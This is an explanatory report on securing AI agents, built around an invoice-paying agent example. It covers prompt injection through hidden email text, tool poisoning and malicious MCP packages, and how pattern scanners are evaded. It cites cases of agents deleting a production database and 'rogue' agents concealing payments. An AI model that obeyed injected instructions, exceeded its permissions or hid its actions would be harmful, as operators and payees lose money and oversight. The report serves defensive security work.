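# Open-source tools for securing AI agents: identity, authorisation and vulnerability scanning

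## What a deployed agent can do and where open tools protect it

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly uses a language model to choose an action, then carries it out through tools. These tools may search a mailbox, change a database or send money, and the agent holds credentials to use them. As with any program that acts for a company, the operator has to control the agent's identity and permissions. This is harder with an agent because the model chooses each action based on the text it receives, including text written by strangers.

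Several kinds of software address this, and much of it is open source. Each kind protects a different stage between a user's request and its effect in the world. Scanners inspect tools before an agent loads them. Identity systems give the agent a name and a limited set of permissions. Policy engines check each proposed action against written rules, and test programs such as garak attack the system to find out which attacks succeed.

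### From request to tool call

A run starts with a request, such as "pay this week's invoices". The agent program combines it with the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and a list of available tools, and sends everything to the model. The model returns either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named operation with given arguments. The agent program, not the model, runs the operation. It then adds the result to the earlier text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer.

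*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) attributes much of the difficulty of agent permissions to the fact that nobody fixes the order of an agent's steps in advance. An agent can reach the same goal by several routes, which may involve different records and services. Permission for one route does not necessarily cover another, so an agent can complete a task but exceed what the user allowed.

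A company might pay its suppliers through an invoice agent. The agent may pay an approved supplier up to 5,000 euros by itself, but someone in the finance department has to approve larger payments. An ordinary invoice for 4,200 euros takes four tool calls: the agent reads the supplier's email, fetches the matching purchase order, sends both to a second agent that checks the invoice against the order, and initiates the transfer.

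The invoice agent reaches the purchase orders through an MCP server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that lets agents find and call tools offered by separate programs, called MCP servers. When the agent connects, the server sends a list of its tools with a description of each, and the agent program passes the descriptions to the model. The company doesn't have to write its own connector, but whoever maintains the server now writes part of the text that steers the model.

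An agent can also load skills, which are reusable packages of instructions, often with code, for a kind of task such as handling tax on foreign invoices. Servers and skills can both change after a company approves them. The maker of one malicious MCP package, postmark-mcp, released fifteen clean versions before adding one line that sent data out, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026).

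### What one email can do

Suppose an attacker emails the invoice mailbox, posing as a real supplier. The attached invoice is for 4,800 euros and includes a real order number. In white text on the white page, the attacker adds that the supplier has changed banks, that finance has already confirmed the new account, and that the payment must go out today. The agent program loads the email like any other, and the model returns a tool call that pays the attacker.

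This is prompt injection, in which text in the data an agent reads gets the model to follow instructions its operator or user did not give. The Help Net Security article, which summarises a June 2026 report by OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, attributes the problem to the design of language models. A model takes in the system prompt, the user's request and any retrieved text as a single stream of tokens, and there is no reliable way to mark some tokens as commands and others as data. A filter can catch many hostile emails, but it cannot give the model a way to separate the two.

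The attacker in this story has no access to the company's bank, but the agent does, and the payment service receives a well-formed request from a recognised client for a sum within the limit. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, a term decades older than language models. It means a program that someone without authority has tricked into misusing authority it legitimately holds.

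The deputy can also gain authority by accident. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes a programming assistant with a powerful token for GitHub, a site where developers keep code. During a handoff, the token leaks to a second agent that should have had few rights. An attacker then sends that agent a crafted request, and the agent deletes a private repository or makes it public. The checking agent in the invoice system only needs to read invoices, so a payment credential leaked to it would expose the system to the same kind of attack.

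The researcher Simon Willison's rule of thumb for judging an agent's exposure to this kind of attack is the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A single injected prompt can make an agent with all three send the data out. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" allows an agent working without human approval to have at most two of the three. The invoice agent breaks this rule on every payment under 5,000 euros, because it reads company records and strangers' emails and sends money out without approval.

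Most products are in the same position. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reports that 98% of 100 rated commercial and publicly available agents combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to take outbound actions. That figure covers what the products can do, which is easier to establish than how well they resist attack. The rating put business process agents, the class closest to the invoice agent, among the better defended. Coding agents and agents that operate a computer through its screen were the most exposed and had the weakest defences.

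### Who is acting, what they may do, and what stops them

Authentication establishes which principal is acting, and authorisation determines what that principal may do. A principal is a person, agent or service to which actions can be attributed and permissions given. In the email attack, authentication works correctly because the request does come from the invoice agent, so stronger passwords or better certificates would not help.

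The authorisation rule is the weak part because it checks only the amount. A better rule would allow a payment only against an open purchase order and only to the account in the company's supplier register. Zhou and Zhang give the general principle that information may influence a decision without granting authority. Here, the agent may take the invoice number and the sum from the email, but the email cannot authorise a new bank account.

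They also distinguish what an agent is able to call from what it is permitted to call, and argue that every boundary needs its own authorisation decision. An agent permitted to read a purchase order needs separate permission to pass it to the checking agent, and separate permission again to make a payment. If an outside firm runs the checking agent, sending it an invoice discloses company data even when the check itself is harmless.

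A policy engine checks a proposed action against a set of rules and returns a decision to allow or deny it. The enforcement point, such as a gateway in front of the payment service, carries out that decision by blocking denied actions. If the invoice agent can run code and also holds the bank credential, it can contact the bank directly, and the policy engine will never receive the request. Complete mediation requires every protected operation to pass through a check. Zhou and Zhang point out that agents make this hard to achieve because one action may set off effects in other tools, agents and outside services.

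Checking which command an agent runs is not enough if an attacker can tamper with the environment where the command runs. The coding tool Cursor had a list of harmless commands, such as `git branch`, that it approved automatically. The list made it easier to exploit a flaw, described by Help Net Security, that let an attacker tamper with this environment so that an approved command delivered the attacker's code.

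In the rating of 100 agents, 38% could complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly react. A bank transfer is often such an action. The invoice agent therefore needs a check before the payment, since an alert afterwards mostly helps investigators.

### The ten risks on OWASP's list

OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, with more than 100 contributors. The table applies each risk to the invoice agent. Its last column is based on the mitigations recommended by Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the OWASP project, and on Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, which maps each risk to part of the toolkit.

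| Risk | What it could mean for the invoice agent | Kind of tool that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An email turns "check and pay" into "pay this account" | Prompt-injection filter, backed by a check on the resulting action |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The permitted payment tool runs with a stranger's account number | Policy engine with an enforcement point, often in an MCP gateway |
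| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The checking agent ends up with the payment credential | Identity system that issues short-lived, narrow access tokens |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An update to the purchase-order server adds hostile instructions | Scanner for MCP servers and skills; signed and pinned versions |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | A skill's script runs commands from an attachment | Sandbox that isolates running code |
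| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | The agent stores "new bank details confirmed" and uses it weeks later | Validation before anything enters memory; separate memories |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | A forged message reports that the invoice passed its check | Signed messages and mutual authentication |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One false supplier record sets off a run of wrong payments | Rate limits and circuit breakers, which halt work after repeated faults |
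| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident summary leads finance to approve a fraud | Approval workflow, possibly with several approvers |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent makes payments nobody requested and conceals them | Runtime monitoring and a way to shut the agent down |

The categories overlap. OWASP connects prompt injection to six of the ten, and the email about the changed bank account is a goal hijack that ends in tool misuse. If the invoice had been for 9,000 euros, the attack would also have needed a human to approve the payment. Sotiropoulos illustrates ASI09 with a supplier payment in which a poisoned memory entry corrupts an assistant's policy check, the assistant reports that the requirements are verified, and a finance operator approves the fraud. The approval threshold protects the company only if the approver can look at the order and the supplier register, not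 just the agent's summary.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) links six of its ten categories to named incidents. In EchoLeak, an email with hidden instructions got Microsoft's Copilot to leak data using the victim's permissions. In another incident, an agent from the coding service Replit deleted a production database. The paper names no incident for identity abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or misplaced human trust. OWASP's June 2026 report fills much of this gap with published flaws, vendor advisories and breach reports for nearly every category. But most of the new attack data comes from coding agents, so an operator of an invoice agent has to reason partly by analogy.

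The match between risks and tools has been tested even less. Microsoft's mapping describes how it designed its own components, and the announcement reports no attacks that they stopped.

### Which of these tools are open

An open standard, such as MCP, is a published specification that anyone may implement. It protects an agent only once someone has built it into a program and configured it properly. Sotiropoulos judged in January 2026 that agent registries, which record which agents exist and their identities, had strong standards but weak implementations.

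An open-source program comes with its source code and a licence to use, change and share it. The maker of an open-core tool publishes the basic program this way and sells further parts under a closed licence. A company choosing an open-core tool should check whether the free part meets its needs, since that part may lack features such as central management of rules.

Agent Security Index, an online directory, gives a rough picture of how many agent security tools are open source. Its *State of AI Agent Security Tools, October 2026* (2026) counted 83 tools on 24 October, of which 21 were purely open source and 16 combined open source with a commercial offer. Together, these 37 open or partly open tools made up 44.6% of the total. Among identity and authorisation tools, the share was 13%.

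| Category | Open or partly open, 24 October 2026 | Latest count, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection filters | 5 of 16 | 5 of 17 |
| Identity and authorisation | 2 of 15 | 2 of 16 |
| MCP gateways and scanners | 11 of 14 | 12 of 17 |
| Red teaming (testing by attack) | 9 of 14 | 10 of 16 |
| Runtime security | 1 of 12 | 3 of 24 |
| Audit and observability | 9 of 12 | 10 of 13 |
| All | 37 of 83 | 42 of 103 |

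The November counts date from between the 9th and the 23rd. Agent Security Index listed 102 tools on the 20th, and its *Agent runtime security & posture* category had gained one more by the 23rd. The share of open tools has fallen to 41%, mainly because the runtime category doubled and nearly all the additions were commercial. The drop is little guide to the market, because the directory is young and part of its growth comes from adding products that already existed.

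The index's selection method also limits what its counts can support. The index checks each entry against the vendor's site, GitHub or another public source, lists tools alphabetically within a category and takes no payment for rank. These rules make an entry more likely to be accurate, but they don't make the list complete or measure how much protection the tools provide. According to Agent Security Index's *Agentmetry*, an entry for a tool that records what coding agents do, no tool on the site has a laboratory result yet.

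The label "open source + commercial" covers more than open core. Agentmetry's maker gives away the sensor under the Apache-2.0 licence and quotes a price for an enterprise pilot, while other makers charge for hosting. One of the 37 tools in October used the Elastic License 2.0, which forbids offering the software as a hosted service, so it doesn't meet the usual definition of open source.

An open licence also doesn't mean that anyone still maintains the program. The index lists five open filters under *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*. Of these, LLM Guard was archived by its maintainers in July 2026 and Vigil last received new code in January 2024, which leaves three for a company that wants a maintained filter. The index's *MCP gateways & scanners* also includes a dormant project, MCP-Shield, whose code last changed in April 2025.

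There are many open tools for inspecting components, testing by attack and keeping records, but few for identity and runtime control. Records alone would not have stopped the fraudulent transfer. In the rating of 100 agents, 37% did well on logging but poorly on the defences that prevent or limit harm. The count of two identity tools probably understates the choice, since general-purpose identity software can serve agents without appearing in a directory of agent security tools. Open standards also help. MCP's authorisation specification builds on OAuth 2.1, a framework for issuing access tokens, but Zhou and Zhang describe the permissions it standardises as coarse. A token might allow the invoice agent to make payments, but limiting it to one invoice, one supplier and one account requires additional mechanisms.

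## Checking tools and skills before an agent uses them

The invoice agent depends on components that other people wrote: the purchase-order server, the foreign-tax skill, and the software packages both load. To check them, the company lists every MCP server, skill and package the agent can load, scans each one, records the exact version it approved, and scans again before accepting a change.

Snyk's *Agent Scan*, an open-source scanner that began as Invariant Labs' mcp-scan, can draw up part of the list. It searches a computer for the configuration files of common agents, such as Claude Code and Cursor, and finds the servers and skills those agents use. If the company built its own agent, someone may have to point the scanner to that agent's configuration file. Listing only names is not enough, because two versions of a server can share a name but offer different tools. *MCP Pitfall Lab*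 (2026), a test framework for MCP servers, instead keeps a bill of materials (a parts list for software) that describes each tool's interface.

### What can be wrong with a component

In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions for the model in one of the tool descriptions that an MCP server sends. The description of a currency converter might tell the model to send the supplier register along with each request. The model receives all the descriptions together, so a poisoned one can influence a payment even if the agent never calls that tool. A skill gives an attacker more room to hide instructions, because most of it is instructions for the agent to follow.

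A component can also change after approval, as postmark-mcp did, or contain accidental programming flaws. The public registry of MCP servers gives an idea of how common each problem is. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 21,643 servers listed there in August 2026 and ran a pattern scanner over the source code of 14,353.

The scanner found no poisoned descriptions. It could only recognise openly worded instructions, so it may have missed disguised ones, but the kind that appears in published demonstrations must be rare in this registry. The most common serious problem was exposure to the network without proper protection, for instance because someone had switched off authentication. About 9.6% of the servers seemed to have this problem, or 6.8% after a correction for false alarms. A purchase-order server with this flaw could reveal the company's orders to anyone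 able to reach it, even without prompt injection.

Changes were far more common, as 40.6% of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had changed a description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. Most had only reworded a description, but 370 had moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an installed agent can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also keeps no record of tool definitions (each tool's name, description and arguments), so nobody can use it to check whether they changed. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day, so a scan at installation can be out of date almost immediately.

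### How the scanners work

Pattern matching, which searches text or code for known signs of trouble, needs the fewest resources. In offline mode, Cisco's open-source MCP scanner compares a server's list of tools with ten sets of rules written in YARA, a pattern language that malware analysts use. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports a test of this mode on 1,907 agent sessions. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the sessions with tampered servers and 16.3% of those with clean servers, so its warnings did not help distinguish the two. The rules missed hidden instructions in unfamiliar wording. They also missed changes to a server's program logic, because the scanner checks only the list of tools the server sends.

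Agent Threat Rules (ATR) is an open format for writing detection rules for agents, which lets different scanners share them. But a rule that looks for certain words still fails when an attacker uses others. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 466 harmless skills in ATR's test set for skills and only 32 malicious ones, too few to show how many kinds of attack the rules would miss.

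Some patterns are much more reliable than others. In Kraishan's study, one person checked 42 findings for each pattern by hand. Reports of a package without a fixed version were correct 39 times, but reports of command injection, a flaw that lets an outsider's text run as a command, were correct only 7 times. A missing version number is visible in a single line, whereas suspicious text is dangerous only if it reaches the command line.

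Code analysis can settle that question by following data through the program. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) describes a tool that traces this data and then runs the server to confirm any flaw it finds. The tool raised no false alarms on the harmless servers it was tested on. It missed kinds of flaw that it had no model of, such as SQL injection, where an attacker slips commands into a database query. Code analysis also requires the code, which a company usually doesn't have if someone else hosts the server.

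Neither method can judge whether a skill's instructions fit its stated purpose. A language model can, but it tends to treat powerful capabilities as malicious. MCPSafetyScanner, a model-based tool in the VIPER-MCP comparison, often treated the ability to read files as evidence of an attack. Snyk's *Technical Report* (2026) argues that simple prompts cannot capture the nuances of a skill's instructions. Agent Scan therefore combines several specialised model judges with fixed rules, according to Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*.

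Scanning is itself risky, because a scanner has to start a server installed on the same computer, and so run its code, to get its list of tools. According to Snyk, Agent Scan asks for the user's consent before it contacts each server, and its background scans do not start local servers by default. It is safer to run the first scan on a machine that holds no bank credentials. Agent Scan also needs a token from Snyk, and Snyk does not accept code from outsiders, so a company that wants an entirely independent tool would need a different scanner.

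### When several scanners check the same skills

Much of the evidence on scanners comes from ClawHub, the public registry of skills for the open-source agent OpenClaw. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 of its skills. VirusTotal pools the results of about seventy antivirus engines, a second scanner matches patterns, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses a model to assess instructions and permissions. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, more than half of the total. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and 468 skills were flagged by all three.

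Some disagreement is expected because the scanners examine different things. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the 206 skills that ClawHub's own review judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 6.8%. Koc and colleagues attribute the gap to malware in bundled program files, which SkillSpector does not fully inspect. Because a language model performed ClawHub's review, these figures measure the scanners' agreement with that review, not their accuracy.

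*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two annotators labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They marked any skill with a concern that a person should review, which is a broader category than malice. The model-based scanner flagged 61% of the skills they marked, VirusTotal 25% and the pattern scanner 22%. The annotators also marked 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These rates apply to a pool of 276 skills whose files had not changed since March 2026, so they may not hold for the whole registry.

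Scanners disagree just as much on Skills.sh, another marketplace. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills. Of the 8,402 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 6,032 were flagged by only one and 33 by all five. The team then took 2,887 cases from several sources that two scanners had both rated as serious, and had a model compare each skill with the software project it came from. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. Most of the flags were therefore probably false alarms, though the model was given only a few hundred lines of each project, and an attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill.

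Tests on labelled examples measure both missed malicious skills and false alarms. Wang and colleagues used 839 malicious and 545 harmless skills from collections they had set aside for testing. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) reports a smaller test with 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills.

| Scanner and setting | Test | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector, model switched off | Wang and colleagues | 0% | 0.6% |
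| Cisco skill scanner, local analysis | Wang and colleagues | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillFortify, offline | Wang and colleagues | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Cisco skill scanner with a small model as judge | *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 85% | 66.7% |
| Experimental pipeline that also runs the skill | *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 85% | 8.3% |

The detection rates are very low partly because Wang and colleagues gave the scanners only each skill's main instruction file, which left out any malicious code in separate scripts. The false-alarm rates depend largely on the ATR test set, which supplied 455 of the 545 harmless skills.

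The experimental pipeline caught as many malicious skills as Cisco's scanner with far fewer false alarms, but it used a much larger model. A fairer comparison keeps the model the same and changes only the evidence. Given only the text of each skill, the pipeline's model caught 54 of the 80 malicious skills and flagged 21 of the 60 harmless ones. Given the full evidence, including what happened when the skill ran, it caught 68 and flagged 5.

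None of these results justify approving a component just because a scanner found nothing. How sensitive the scanner should be depends on how many components need checking. A registry with 60,000 skills cannot have people review two thirds of them. The invoice agent may use only ten components, so its operator can use a sensitive scanner that raises many false alarms and have someone read every component it flags.

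### How many skills are malicious

Help Net Security's *Open-source tool Sage puts a security layer between AI agents* cites a widely repeated figure that nearly 15% of skills contain malicious instructions. The figure comes from Gen, the security company that makes Sage, a program that checks an agent's actions and scans its plugins at the start of each session.

Gen (2026) published its figure for malicious skills on 4 February in a press release for its own skill scanner, as a share of "the skills seen". A day later, Corrons (2026), in *How to use OpenClaw safely*, applied the figure to OpenClaw skills in general and said that the malicious instructions included prompts to download malware or steal data. Neither text gives the number of skills, how Gen chose them or how it decided which were malicious. Without this information, nobody can check the figure or apply it to another registry.

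Holzbauer and colleagues later found that Gen's scanner gave a failing verdict to 13.76% of about 62,000 skills on Skills.sh, which suggests a possible explanation. If the original figure also came from automatic verdicts, it would be the share of skills flagged, and many of those flags could be false alarms.

The share of skills found to be malicious varies widely between studies where the number examined is known. Koc and colleagues cite an audit by the security company Koi that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, or 12%. Snyk examined 3,984 skills and found a critical security problem in 13.4%, but confirmed only 76 malicious payloads, equivalent to at most 1.9% of the skills. Between March and May 2026, ESET (2026), another security company, analysed 900,000 skills from popular repositories and classified just over 3,000 as malicious, or 0.3%.

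Timing may explain part of the gap. Bitdefender found malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed from the first few weeks, according to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks. ClawHub later introduced scanning, but Unit 42 still found five malicious skills there that it had not blocked. Definitions also matter, because a skill with a careless security flaw is not necessarily malicious.

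The rate also determines how useful a warning is. At ESET's rate, 300 randomly chosen skills would include about one malicious skill. The experimental pipeline in the table would probably catch it, but would also flag about 25 harmless ones.

### Versions, hashes and signatures

A scan applies only to the files it examined, so the company has to make sure that the agent runs those same files. Version pinning makes the agent program load a specific version of a server, such as 1.4.2, instead of the newest one. But on some systems, a publisher can change the files without changing the version number.

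A hash, a short value calculated from a file's contents, is more reliable because any change to the file produces a different hash. The company stores the hash of each approved package and refuses to load any package whose hash doesn't match. It can also check the hash of a server's list of tool definitions each time the agent connects. For remote servers, Kraishan also recommends pinning the host and alerting the user if it changes.

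Skills need the same treatment, because a marketplace may not store the skills it lists. Skills.sh, for example, downloads them directly from GitHub. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on Skills.sh and another marketplace that pointed to seven abandoned repositories, which a stranger could have taken over by registering the old account name. A company that keeps its own copy of each approved skill avoids this problem. But pinning also delays security fixes, so someone has to scan and approve new versions promptly.

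A digital signature identifies who published a tool's definition. Under the proposed Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), providers sign each version of the definition. According to Zhou and Zhang, the signed definition also declares the permissions the tool needs, but the services involved still have to enforce those limits. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the definition since it was signed, but not that the tool is safe. The maker of postmark-mcp could have signed the malicious release as easily as the fifteen clean ones.

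### An update to the purchase-order server

Suppose the company has approved version 1.4.2 of its purchase-order server. The server's `get_purchase_order` tool takes an order number and returns the order. In version 1.4.3, the tool has the same name, description and arguments, but it also sends a copy of every order to an outside address. The agent still receives the correct order, so its payments look normal.

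| Check | If the company runs the server | If the vendor hosts the server |
|---|---|---|
| Scan of tool descriptions | Finds nothing new | Finds nothing new |
| Hash of tool definitions | Matches | Matches |
| Vendor's signature on the definitions | Valid | Valid |
| Pinned host | Does not apply | Matches |
| Hash of the package | Differs, so the update does not load | No package to check |
| Code analysis | May find the new connection | No code to analyse |

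If the company runs the server itself, the package hash blocks version 1.4.3 until someone has reviewed it. The reviewer should compare the new code with the approved version, because one added line is easier to notice in a list of changes than in the whole program. A test run with invented orders could also reveal the connection to the outside address, unless the code waits for real data or a later date.

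If the vendor hosts the server, the change may happen without a new version number, and none of these checks would detect it. The company then has to trust the vendor with every order the agent looks up. If the company ran its own copy, it could also block all outgoing connections except the one to the order database, which would stop the copying even if a reviewer had approved the update by mistake.

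## Giving an agent its own identity

Once the company has approved its purchase-order server, the server needs a way to identify the program calling it. Many services use an API key for this, a long string that the caller sends with every request, and accept any caller that has it. If the invoice agent, the checking agent and a reporting script all use the same key, nobody can tell from the service's log which one looked up an order.

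A shared key is also hard to withdraw. If it leaks from the reporting script, the company has to withdraw it, which cuts off both agents until someone installs a new key everywhere. A separate key for each agent would fix the log and make withdrawal easier, but anyone who copied an agent's key could still pose as that agent.

The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains standards for logging in, warns that when an agent uses an employee's login, the logs don't show which of them took an action. If a clerk's account paid a fraudster, investigators would not know whether the clerk or the agent had done it.

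A company's agents often share credentials for organisational reasons. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) describes platforms where employees create agents for each channel or project. The employee who creates an agent usually has no authority to issue credentials for the services it will use, so all the company's agents end up sharing one credential.

### How common static keys are

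A static credential, such as an ordinary API key, stays valid for a long time, often until someone cancels it. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a survey by the security company Astrix, reported that 53% of MCP servers relied on static credentials, while 8.5% used OAuth access tokens. Skverer collected 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model read each one's README, the file that introduces a project. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real MCP server, so the percentages are based on fewer than 4,000 servers.

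The model could not identify the credential type for another 26.4%. Even if all these servers used OAuth, static credentials would still be more common. But a README may be out of date or mention only one of several options, and the sample leaned towards popular projects. Astrix also sells a product that replaces static credentials.

The survey mostly describes how a server logs in to the service behind it, such as GitHub. For the invoice agent, the equivalent is the purchase-order server's own password for the order database. The survey doesn't show how agents identify themselves to the server.

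The figures date from October 2025, and the shares may have changed since. Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* reports that three in four plugins for one product, Microsoft's Security Copilot, can use an API key. This count doesn't measure how many customers choose that option.

A key can also leak from where it is stored. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes official MCP servers for Google Maps, GitLab and the Postgres database that took their credentials from command-line arguments or environment variables, which often come from a configuration file. Anyone who can read that file has the key. With its survey, Astrix released MCP Secret Wrapper, an open-source tool that fetches the key from a secure vault when the server starts. This keeps the key out of the file, but, as Skverer acknowledges, the key may still be long-lived and give broad access.

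### How SPIFFE and SPIRE issue an identity

A workload identity is a verifiable name for a running program. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for such names, and SPIRE is an open-source program that issues them. Both work for any software, including agents.

Each name belongs to a trust domain, which is a group of programs whose identities come from the same authority. The company might have one trust domain for its live systems and another for testing. In the first, the invoice agent could have this identifier:

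`spiffe://company.example/finance/invoice-agent`

The checking agent would have its own name, ending in `checking-agent`. Anyone can write down a name, so a program also needs a document signed by the trust domain's authority to prove the name is its own. This can be an X.509 certificate, the kind that websites use, or a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short piece of signed text. SPIFFE recommends certificates wherever possible, because a thief who intercepts a JWT can use it until it expires, while a certificate is useless without the matching private key, which its holder never sends.

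Before SPIRE can issue anything, an administrator has to register the invoice agent. The registration entry contains the agent's identifier and the properties that a process must have to receive it. Suppose the agent runs on a machine rented from Amazon's cloud service, AWS, under a Linux account called `invoice`. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the steps that follow:

1. A local SPIRE program starts on the machine. It gets a document from AWS that identifies the machine and sends it to the SPIRE server.
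2. The server checks the document with AWS and gives the local program an identity of its own.
3. The server sends over the registration entries for that machine, including the one for the invoice agent.
4. The local program requests a certificate for each entry. The server signs the certificates, and the local program stores them.
5. The invoice agent starts and asks the local program for its identity. It doesn't send a password or key.
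6. The local program asks the operating system which process is calling and which account it runs under.
7. The account matches the registration entry, so the local program gives the agent its certificate and private key. It also supplies a trust bundle, a set of root certificates for checking the identities of other programs.

SPIRE's documentation calls the local program an "agent", though it has nothing to do with AI.

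An API key is a secret that someone has to deliver to the agent and keep safe. SPIRE avoids this by using AWS to verify the machine's identity and the operating system to verify the process's.

The agent can now connect to the purchase-order server through mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which each side checks the other's certificate against its trust bundle and proves that it holds the private key matching its own certificate. This confirms that the caller is the invoice agent and that the agent has reached the real server. Someone who took over the server's network address would fail these checks without the server's certificate and private key.

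Certificates are short-lived, and the agent automatically gets a new one before the old one expires. To withdraw the agent's identity, an administrator deletes its registration entry, and SPIRE stops renewing the certificate. If certificates last an hour, a stolen one works for an hour at most, and the company's other programs are unaffected.

### Where the checks can fail

Mutual TLS identifies only the program at the other end of the connection. If the invoice agent calls the purchase-order server through a gateway, the gateway ends the agent's connection and opens a new one, so the server receives the gateway's certificate. The Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, addresses this with a design in which the agent uses its private key to sign a small token for each request. The gateway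 can pass the token along, and the server can verify that it came from the agent. The token names its intended recipient and expires quickly, so it is harder to reuse if stolen.

SPIFFE also assumes that a malicious program cannot steal another program's credentials, and leaves the operator to ensure this. That is harder when an agent runs other people's code. Suppose the foreign-tax skill includes a script, and the invoice agent runs it under the `invoice` account. If the registration entry checks only the account, the script can request a certificate and receive the invoice agent's identity. The company should run such scripts under a different account or in a separate container, where they can't access the agent's private key or obtain its identity.

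SPIRE checks only the properties an administrator has registered. If it checks only an account name, it won't detect that someone has replaced the agent's model or loaded an unapproved skill. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes tying each agent's identity to evidence such as a signature of its current code and model, and checking this evidence at every critical operation. An agent altered after approval could then lose its access. The company would have to revise the evidence with each approved change, or a routine update would lock the agent out.

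### The IETF draft on agent identity

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies these standards to AI agents. It treats an agent as a workload (a running program) that happens to call a language model and tools. Its model, the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), is a list of functions that an operator needs, not a product. AIMS starts with an identifier, adds credentials and a way to issue them, and then uses them for authentication and authorisation. It also includes monitoring and written policy.

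The draft requires each agent to have exactly one WIMSE identifier, which can be a SPIFFE identifier, and a credential that is cryptographically tied to that identifier and has an expiry date. It calls static API keys an "antipattern" because they are usually long-lived, hard to replace and not tied to any identity.

The draft also forbids giving the language model access to credentials. In the invoice system, the model returns a tool call with the supplier's account number and the amount, and the agent program adds the credential when it sends the request to the payment service. The model never receives the credential, so a hostile email cannot get the model to reveal it. To follow this rule, the company also has to check what the agent's tools can access. If a tool can read a file that contains an API key, an injected instruction could make the model request that file.

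The WIMSE group has adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft, which has continued as `draft-ietf-wimse-aims` since September 2026. The requirements described here come from the July version, the last before the name change. The group may still revise them, since an adopted draft is not a standard. In June 2026, the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* listed seven documents from the group, all still drafts, including the basic architecture and the identifier format. SPIFFE and SPIRE are already in use, so a company can start with them and adopt the newer parts later.

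### Existing standards or a new kind of identity

Supporters of AIMS argue that most of the necessary technology already exists. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of the draft's origins, calls the problem an "assembly gap" because the standards work at very large scale, but nobody had explained how to combine them for agents. New proposals kept reinventing token formats and credential management, which wastes effort and could leave a company's agents unable to identify themselves to each other's services.

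The case for new mechanisms is strongest when agents work across companies. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, argues that existing mechanisms were designed for a single trust domain and few handoffs. But an agent might pass work to a second company's agent, which passes part of it to a third company's.

Decentralised identifiers, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, are one alternative. The owner of an identifier can create it without a central authority and publish a matching public key for others to look up. An agent could then prove that it controls the key, even to a company that had never dealt with its operator. But a fraudster can create an identifier too, so the company still needs a statement from someone it trusts about who operates the agent.

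SpruceID (2026), which makes digital identity software, wants agents to have their own identity and a set of capabilities that software grants for specific purposes. It objects to requiring a new OAuth connection with human involvement for each interaction. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* reports that Estonia plans to give agents digital identities and that China plans a unified identity framework for all agents.

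The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) favours building on existing standards. It published ten principles for agent identity in October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet all of them.

The invoice agent mostly deals with the company's own services, so SPIFFE covers most of what it needs. Even if an outside firm ran the checking agent, the two companies could exchange trust bundles, which let each verify certificates from the other's trust domain. This is practical for a few long-term partners, but a marketplace where thousands of unfamiliar agents come and go would need a method that requires less setup.

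### How much one identity should cover

Suppose the company runs three copies of the invoice agent at busy times. It could give them one shared identity, one each, or a new one for every invoice. The standards allow any of these choices. SPIFFE defines a workload as software with a single purpose that may run as several copies. According to the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts*, the WIMSE group's charter calls a workload "a running instance", while its architecture draft allows for one or more instances.

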